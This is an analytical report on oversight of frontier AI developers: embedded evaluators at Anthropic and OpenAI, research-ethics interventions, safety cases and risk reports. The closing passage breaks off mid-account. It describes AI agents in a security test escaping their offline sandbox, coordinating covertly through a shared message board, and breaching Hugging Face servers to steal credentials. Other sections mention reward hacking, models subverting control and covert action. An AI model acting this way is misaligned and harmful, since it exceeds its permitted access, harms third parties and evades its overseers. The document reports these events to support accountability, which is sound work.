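In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed employees about their use of its models, but METR thought that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. It is a good sign for METR's independence that it published this criticism while having privileged access, and that it returned to the company three months later.

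The second visit was much longer. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power used in training, staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

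METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the main estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, that is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

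To limit recursive self-improvement, a regulator would need to know how much of the acceleration in AI R&D comes from AI and how much from new ideas or more computers. This is also the part of companies' claims that outsiders are least able to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

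Anthropic said it redacted confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real safety concern, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals go faster too. It would also be commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest motivated a particular redaction.

METR stressed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, but some readers drew strong conclusions from the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away. He may be right, but the published figures range from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old rate, so anyone who concludes that the rate has doubled is relying heavily on METR's judgement.

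### How a redaction changed the meaning of "less than 2"

Anthropic's August risk report has a public version and a fuller private version that METR was allowed to read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their statements about the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Someone who read only that version would probably assume the company was confident that the true figure was below 2.

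In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that the true figure follows a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The probability that it is above 2 is then

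P(Z > (2 − 1.97) / 0.2) = P(Z > 0.15) ≈ 44%

where Z is a standard normal variable. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, the probability is still about 38%. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would bring these numbers down somewhat, but not close to zero. The public sentence was defensible as a summary of the central estimate, and it still hid a substantial chance that the figure was on the other side of the line. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

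The missing detail was relevant to the company's own safety commitments. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the report's public version had little reason to suspect this. They know now because METR had seen the private version and was free to say that it disagreed.

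### What OpenAI agreed with four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced its first planned programme of embedded assessments, a pilot with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test OpenAI's claims that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.
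- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for an assessment of OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task.
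- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The first three are clearly assessing OpenAI. Goodfire's role is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count for less as an independent check.

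OpenAI restricts whom the assessors can talk to. It has approved a list of employees for Apollo to speak with. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This will deter the people assessors would most like to hear from. An engineer with a complaint about management is unlikely to make it with management's knowledge, especially as AI companies have dismissed researchers they accused of sharing information.

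The pilot also has an unusual rule that Apollo may not publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI attests to it, meaning formally confirms it, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, if an employee mentioned that reviewers ignored an alarm, Apollo could publish this if it found the alarm in a log. If there was no log and OpenAI would not confirm the story, readers would learn only that Apollo had been unable to settle a question about alarms. That wouldn't show that the employee was right, but readers could no longer treat OpenAI's monitoring as verified by Apollo.

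The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and makes some findings more reliable, since the company has to vouch for them. But it also lets the company veto testimony that nobody can confirm from documents, and a badly run safety process may well leave few documents.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the agreement. They are valuable, as METR's work at Anthropic demonstrated, because readers would otherwise assume the published evidence was complete.

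Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most candid account of the conditions for outside assessors. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' work. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

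Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It will share its findings about such models with the committee but may not publish them. This restriction matters because evaluators went inside the companies largely to examine internal models, which outsiders could not do.

### What Altman and Amodei promised

On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers the promise unfulfilled. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI may have met that commitment without keeping Altman's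 promise.

Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny. Amodei promised access like that of the company's own risk-assessment teams, along with desks, company laptops and an ongoing presence. The table compares METR's second visit to Anthropic with OpenAI's pilot, using the questions from Charnock and colleagues.

| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic, August to October | OpenAI's pilot |
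|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least monitoring, security controls and alignment | How far AI speeds up research | Mainly alignment and monitoring, divided among four organisations |
| Information | The same access as comparable employees | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews, but no unrestricted access to systems or unreleased models | Selected models, tests and records, with limits on contact with staff |
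| Length and timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after incidents | 11 weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Independence | Editorial control and no significant commercial ties | No payment, but free use of models | No payment to Transluce, whose staff OpenAI must approve |
| Publication | Detailed quarterly reports with narrow redactions | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Redaction of confidential material, and nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
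| Escalation | A senior safety employee, then the board | METR described no formal procedure after its March visit | For Transluce, executives and then the Foundation's safety committee |

Neither arrangement gives outsiders the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's pilot covers more subjects and has a clearer route for complaints. METR's work at Anthropic covered one subject in more depth and has already produced a report with uncomfortable findings, while OpenAI's four assessors have not yet published anything from the pilot.

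Amodei promised that Anthropic would redact only what was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else. METR's agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR started its second visit a month before Amodei made his promise, so the terms may not be those he had in mind. The promised limit might have changed little in practice, because nearly everything about how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive. A stricter rule would make Anthropic explain each redaction to someone who could overrule it.

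### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI's own models can access those messages when employees use the models for work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

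A company has legitimate reasons to keep outsiders off its messaging system, which contains private remarks and business plans as well as discussions of safety. It could address most of these concerns by opening only the relevant channels, or by letting assessors search for messages about a particular incident. A complete ban is harder to justify, especially for Apollo, which has to judge whether models have misbehaved during internal use. Employees often discuss such misbehavior informally before anyone writes a report.

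OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

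The point about standards is only partly fair. No regulator has set any, and a first attempt will naturally be cautious, but Altman did not need an industry standard to know roughly what access his employees have. The AI Evaluator Forum had also already published minimum conditions for independent assessments, which Transluce will use to document the terms it worked under. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had issued seven principles by 22 September, including that a company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

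Transluce and OpenAI's promise to go further is easier to test. They intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. By then Transluce should have published its list of the requests OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to see whether OpenAI grants them the second time.

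## Whether structured reflection changes what researchers do

Outside assessors usually arrive after a company has made its main choices about a model. The people who make those choices could question them much earlier. Over the past two decades, researchers have tested several ways of getting scientists and engineers to question their own choices, mostly at universities and academic conferences.

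Reflection can lead someone to notice a problem, write about it, or change the work, and people can easily do one without the others. An engineer might notice that a collection of face photographs includes people who never agreed to be included, mention this in a paper, and train a model on the photographs anyway. Most studies measure noticing or writing, because remarks and words are easy to count. Showing that reflection changed the work is harder, because it requires some idea of what people would have done without reflecting.

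### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, both good and bad. Authors could write that the requirement didn't apply to them, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Theorists opted out most often (25%), and people who worked on the social aspects of machine learning hardly ever did (1%). To measure tone, the researchers counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. This method is crude because an author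 who mentions a cure for a disease may not use any of the positive words.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a random sample of 300 statements to find out which problems researchers had noticed. Bias or fairness came up in 24% of them, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Efficiency was more common than any of these, at 30%, but researchers often didn't explain who would benefit from it. Some wrote only about technical progress. Even so, the requirement probably led to more discussion of harm, since another group had found that influential machine learning papers almost never discussed it.

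There is much less reason to think the statements changed the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors wrote them near the end of a project, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had spent less than two hours on the statement. Spending an hour on it after the experiments are finished might still affect which project an author chooses next, but neither team followed authors to find out.

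OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on those questions. So a company can put serious effort into these statements, though a long one doesn't show that the researchers built the model differently.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. Authors could answer it without changing their research.

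### What authors did after an ethics flag

A more recent study followed papers long enough to look for changes in the work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns, and it publishes submissions and their reviews even when the papers are rejected. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 of those and checked whether these addressed the reviewers' concerns.

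In 217 cases (49%), the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), or two-thirds of the cases with a visible change, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms or toning down a claim. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods or procedures. Some removed identifying information, added a safety evaluation or obtained consent.

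The 17% figure could overstate or understate the effect of flags. Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones, so they can't rule out that some authors would have made the same changes anyway. But the figure could also be too low, because the study leaves out people who abandoned a project after a flag and includes flags that may not have deserved a response. The researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers, and in most of them only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern.

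Those histories suggest why so few authors changed their methods. Authors often conceded part of the criticism while reviewers could still raise the paper's score. After a rejection, they submitted the paper elsewhere and dropped the concession. Only three of the 25 authors agreed to an interview. None of the three described the reviews as a reason to redirect the research, and one compared peer review to a coin flip.

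Nishi and colleagues would require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags, so that an independent reviewer could look at those concerns again. They would also have authors submit their plans for ethical review before writing the full paper, when it is easier to change a dataset or an experiment.

### Grants that depend on a review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes a similar approach to research grants. Researchers applying for money from one of the university's AI programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from fields including medicine, philosophy and computer science comments on the plan. The programme releases the money only once the review is complete.

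Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that the panel considered six large grants and 35 smaller ones in its first year. It asked the researchers on all six large projects and ten of the smaller ones to respond to its comments, and eventually supported every project. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panel members raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey after the review, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. The sample was small, so this figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% according to Stanford University.

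Interviews give a better idea of what "influenced" meant. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something specific they had changed. One of them had been planning to measure well-being in buildings and was now thinking of making privacy the main research question. Six were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to affect their project, and five saw no effect on their design. The last researcher thought the panel's comments could have made a difference but had already collected the data.

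Sometimes the panel accepted a promise about what a team would write. A team that planned to measure stress at work had recognised that oppressive employers or governments might use the technology to watch and harm people, but had proposed no specific safeguards. After discussions with the panel, it promised to explain the importance of its privacy protections in every paper from the project. That could influence other researchers, but it is a smaller concession than leaving out a feature that an employer could abuse. By contrast, a team building AI tutors agreed to constrain its design by assuming that a teacher would always be in the room.

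Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure anyone's attitudes or habits before the review, and a few researchers applied to the programme because it included a review. The study also had no comparison group. Everyone surveyed would have gone through the review again, but this is weak evidence that it works, because people can enjoy a discussion without changing what they do.

Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024. Researchers on one proposal wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. The examples in the application form helped them realise that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more help. This case is encouraging, but it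 would be more useful to know how many of the other projects kept their promises. The review's design includes a yearly check in each researcher's grant report, so Stanford may already have much of the information needed to find out.

### Datasheets for engineers

A datasheet is a document that answers standard questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, whom it includes and what people should not use it for. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems. She gave machine learning engineers a face recognition task with a dataset they had never seen, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some of them had a datasheet (11 of the 23 participants in the version of the study published in 2021).

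The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier, mentioned them more often, and relied heavily on the datasheet to understand the problems they noticed. Because Boyd had a comparison group, this is better evidence about noticing than the impact statements or the Stanford survey. But the group was small, and the engineers had no product to finish and no manager waiting for it, so the study provides little evidence about what they would do with a flawed dataset at work.

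A datasheet also helps only if someone has filled it in honestly and well. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* describes interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who answered the standard questions about data they worked with. They usually documented data in an "ad hoc and myopic" way, and they tended not to see how the questions related to responsible AI. Someone reading a datasheet may notice a problem that its writer recorded without recognizing it as one.

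AI tools can now prompt this kind of reflection too. In 2024 Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, which uses the instructions someone is writing for an AI application to find news stories about related accidents and suggest who might be harmed. After using it, the study's 42 prototype builders were better at identifying possible harms on their own. The study again measured whether people noticed harms, not whether they built safer products. A frontier developer using such a tool would have to choose the underlying model carefully, since it could end up relying on a model to find objections to that model's own release.

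### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy, joined an engineering laboratory that worked on nanotechnology and regularly asked its researchers about the decisions they were making. He wanted to make them aware of their choices without trying to change them, but one researcher altered several decisions as a result, according to *Nanotechnology and society*.

Fisher developed this into a programme called socio-technical integration research, which has placed social scientists in more than 30 university and company laboratories in about a dozen countries, for 12 weeks each. *Sociotechnical integration research* sets out three stages. At the start, engineers' decisions already involve social and ethical considerations, whether or not anyone is thinking about them. The engineers then recognise this, and finally take it into account deliberately.

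Suppose an engineer is about to give an AI agent internet access during a training run, and a visitor asks why. The engineer replies that previous runs had it, then realises this one doesn't need it. The run is now safer, without anyone writing a statement or holding a meeting. A conversation like this can affect small technical decisions that a review panel would never hear about, and it happens before the engineer is heavily committed to the answer.

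Laboratory researchers often assessed the visits favourably. One suggested including them in every PhD project, according to a summary of the programme's results on Grantome, a database of research grants. It is hard to know how much weight to give these assessments, because the laboratories had agreed to take part and the person who asked the questions also reported what changed. The engineer in my example might also have turned off internet access the next day anyway.

 

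A randomised trial addressed some of these weaknesses, though it concerned ordinary research ethics rather than danger to society. For *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues recruited 34 science and engineering laboratories with 184 members. They randomly assigned some laboratories to two discussions, totalling two and a half hours, about authorship and data management. A graduate student from each of these laboratories helped lead the discussions. The other laboratories only filled in the surveys.

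More than four months later, members of the laboratories that had held the discussions rated conversation about ethics as better in quality and more relevant to their work. The odds that they reported having an authorship policy rose about eightfold compared with the other laboratories, but Plemmons and colleagues warn that people may simply have realised that an existing practice counted as a policy. There was no detectable effect on whether members reported a policy for managing data, which is discouraging because data management was one of the two subjects they had discussed.

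The trial relied on self-reports, and only about 7% of laboratories took part, despite the offer of a $1,000 travel grant. The researchers also counted fewer disagreements as an improvement, which makes sense for quarrels about authorship. But in a company deciding whether a model is safe, fewer disagreements could equally mean that people had stopped objecting.

### A premortem on a model release

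People sometimes notice a problem and keep quiet. McDermott (2023) attended a workshop at which the psychologist Gary Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but gave Klein the benefit of the doubt. Klein was demonstrating why he had invented the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member explains why. Finding fault becomes part of everyone's task, so nobody has to volunteer to object.

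Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent in three weeks that can edit its customers' code. The person leading the premortem announces that it is now six months later and the company has withdrawn the agent after a disaster. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down what happened. They then read their reasons aloud while someone records them, and nobody may argue yet. The Uncertainty Project suggests that the team can then estimate how likely each failure is, before deciding which risks need a plan. Three of the answers might look like this:

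| What went wrong | Who wrote it | Estimated chance | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a customer's database on a Saturday, and nobody saw the alarm until Monday | A monitoring engineer | 10% | Pause the agent automatically after an alarm |
| Instructions hidden in a web page made the agent send passwords to a stranger | A security tester | 5% | Block outside connections unless the customer allows them |
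| The company adjusted the model after its last safety tests, and the new version behaved worse | An evaluator | 2% | Repeat the tests and delay the release by a week |

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

If an automatic pause cut the first risk from 10% to 2%, the total would fall to about 9%. The estimates are guesses, but they help the team see which change would do the most good.

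So far the team has only noticed the risks. Listing them in the system card or a safety case would at least warn customers or reviewers, but the database will be safer only if engineers build the automatic pause before the release. The evaluator's suggestion is the hardest test of whether the company takes the risks seriously, because it would delay the release. A manager could easily accept the two technical fixes but decide that a 2% risk doesn't justify a week's delay.

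### The claim of a 30% gain

Popular accounts of the premortem often cite a 30% improvement. The figure comes from Klein, whom Collins quotes in *The premortem* as writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

That study compared the explanations people gave for events but did not test whether they were correct. iDoneThis, a business blog, repeats the 30% figure but then reports more accurately that people came up with reasons more efficiently, and often in more detail, when they thought of an event as certain. This is a good reason to tell a team that its plan has failed instead of asking what might go wrong, but it is not evidence that the team will predict the real cause.

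A count of reasons doesn't show whether a premortem helped a team find more real dangers. Suppose a team lists ten possible causes of failure, four of which are real dangers, and a premortem adds three more causes, a 30% increase. If all three are false alarms, the team has more to investigate but has found no more real dangers than before. If all three are real, it has found 75% more real dangers.

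Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested the method more directly. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them assess it in one of five ways. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

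Lower confidence is useful if a team is overconfident, as many are, but it would be a mistake to abandon a good plan because an exercise made everyone nervous. The students didn't carry out the plan, so the experiment couldn't show whether a premortem leads to fewer failures. One of the three researchers also invented the technique. A premortem takes so little effort that a company could reasonably use one on this evidence, but it should not tell regulators that the method has made a release 30% safer.

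### From universities to AI companies

Some of this evidence concerns companies. About 39% of the NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and papers written entirely by industry authors opted out slightly less often than academic ones. The results on noticing probably carry over to companies fairly well, because a datasheet or a premortem works mainly by directing attention. But an engineer who has worked with the same data for a year may notice less than Boyd's participants, who were seeing theirs for the first time.

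The findings about researchers changing their work are less likely to carry over to frontier developers. A professor with a small grant can usually redesign a study without asking anyone. At a frontier developer, the engineer who notices a problem may have no authority over the training run or the release date, and whoever does may be worried about a rival. Academics are under pressure to publish, but a late paper does them far less harm than a late model does a company. Only 17% of the resubmitted papers in Nishi and colleagues' study had changed methods or procedures, and it would be optimistic to expect more from a company that has more to lose and no one insisting on a change.

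However, a company could copy the part of the Stanford review that gave it influence. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that industry might tie a similar review to hiring decisions, but a frontier developer would do better to tie it to computing power. The company could withhold computing power from a large training run until a panel had reviewed the plan and the researchers had responded. The review would then happen before the company had spent most of the money, when changing the plan costs least. The panel would need members who don't benefit from the run going ahead, and it would have to check later whether the researchers had done what they promised.

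Companies are also well placed to run the missing trials. A company could randomly assign internal projects to a premortem or the usual planning meeting, then have people count changes to permissions, tests and deadlines without knowing which projects had the premortem. Suppose 17% of projects normally make a substantial change and the company hopes to double that. It would need about 100 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large developer could reach that number with internal experiments and evaluations, though none releases that many frontier models. It could then follow the projects to see whether those with more changes had fewer accidents.

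## How leading AI companies examine their own work

Frontier developers look for faults in their own work by auditing products, publishing risk reports, writing safety cases and investigating accidents. The value of each procedure depends on whether it happens before the harm, whether it changes a decision, and whether the reviewer can say no.

### An audit before launch

In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It describes how a company can audit an AI product before launching it, and borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance. The audit has five stages:

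- **Scoping.** Auditors compare the product's intended use with the company's stated principles and ask whom it could harm.
- **Mapping.** They find out who is responsible for each part, interview those people, and list the ways the product could fail.
- **Collecting documents.** They check that the team has produced the records it should have, such as datasheets.
- **Testing.** They try to make the product fail, and estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be.
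- **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage and write a plan for fixing the problems.

The company's managers then decide whether to launch, though an auditor can contribute to a refusal. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share their employer's interests, but thought the auditors' access to the company's work partly made up for this. They illustrated the procedure with imaginary products, including a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles, so the paper offers no evidence that such an audit changes what a real company does.

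The procedure also assumes the danger starts at launch. This works for a photo booth, which can't hurt anyone before it leaves the workshop, but not for a model that can break into another company's systems during a test. Developers have therefore had to begin their reviews earlier.

### Claims, evidence and objections

A safety case requires the people who want to go ahead with a project to argue that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) specifies that the argument must be defensible and apply to a given context. The argument starts with a claim, such as "this bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry". Engineers support the claim with evidence, perhaps a successful load test, and then look for objections that would defeat it. If the test took place in summer and the steel becomes brittle in the cold, the claim fails until somebody tests the bridge in winter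 or closes it in freezing weather.

British offshore oil operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The law barred a platform from operating until an outside regulator had accepted its safety case.

A safety case does not guarantee safety. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. AI developers face the same temptation to assume a new model is safe whenever the previous one caused no disaster.

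*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies set up processes for producing and reviewing safety cases, and that governments consider using the cases to check compliance with future rules. For now, the company that writes an AI safety case also decides whether to accept it.

### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's risk reports already look much like safety cases. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has rules for what the reports contain, what the company may redact and when outsiders review them. The 186-page report published on 14 August covers events up to 15 July. It considers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that only the first has a formal risk model.

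That model divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

(chance that it exists) × (harm if it does) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

and the total is the sum of the three. Anthropic then makes a series of claims about these quantities. It claims, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Together the claims imply a very low risk. Anthropic rated the risk "low" instead, one step higher, because it was less certain than before.

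The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on a claim that affects several of the quantities at once. Anthropic argues that its models are probably bad at acting covertly, and accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose that, if models can't hide, a dangerous flaw has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%. If models can hide, the figures might be 5% and 80%, which gives 4%. A company that saw a 10% chance of being wrong about hiding would have to average the two results:

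0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.49%

That is almost five times the figure it would get by assuming the claim is true. These numbers are invented, but they show why one doubtful claim can matter more than several well-supported ones.

Anthropic believed it would notice misbehaviour, but Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company that its models' first break-in had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began searching its evaluation records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and eight days after the period covered by the risk report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of the incidents to a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why nobody at Anthropic noticed.

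A company can also easily claim more than its evidence supports. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic corrected a passage on its monitoring to say that people had tried to defeat only one important component of the system. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but readers of the original could have thought that the whole system had passed such a test.

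Anthropic is candid about failures in its August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, lists other failures in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including repeated exposure of models' reasoning to grading and an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He thinks Anthropic disclosed much of this without having to, and his opinion of the company improved moderately.

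These disclosures came after the failures, and it is hard to find a decision that the report changed. Anthropic cited it as a reason not to pause work on its most capable models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A risk report can justify going ahead if the risk is low, but a review that could only support going ahead would be of little use. Anthropic also sets the thresholds. Mowshowitz observes that it had reworded them, and that its definition for biological weapons now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He worries that this overlooks other ways a model could help someone make such weapons.

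People outside management have some power over the reports. In April, Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review and approve the reviewers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the Trust and the board must approve a report when the decision to proceed rests partly on the argument that other companies create much of the risk anyway. Outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable", a very high bar. The company has also redacted a lot. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, which did include a review by Claude. That review raised some of Mowshowitz's concerns, but Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment and can't refuse anything on the company's behalf.

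### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the most detailed self-review that any frontier developer has published. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI released a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, and a longer account, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also had outside security advisers check its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research ran the separate investigation described earlier.

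Two models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use security flaws. One of them, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left one another messages in a shared system, reached the internet and searched other companies' computers for the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. A few agents refused to take part, and some discussed whether their actions were allowed.

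OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios drew attention to them in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with the next incident did not realize how important these observations were.

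On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

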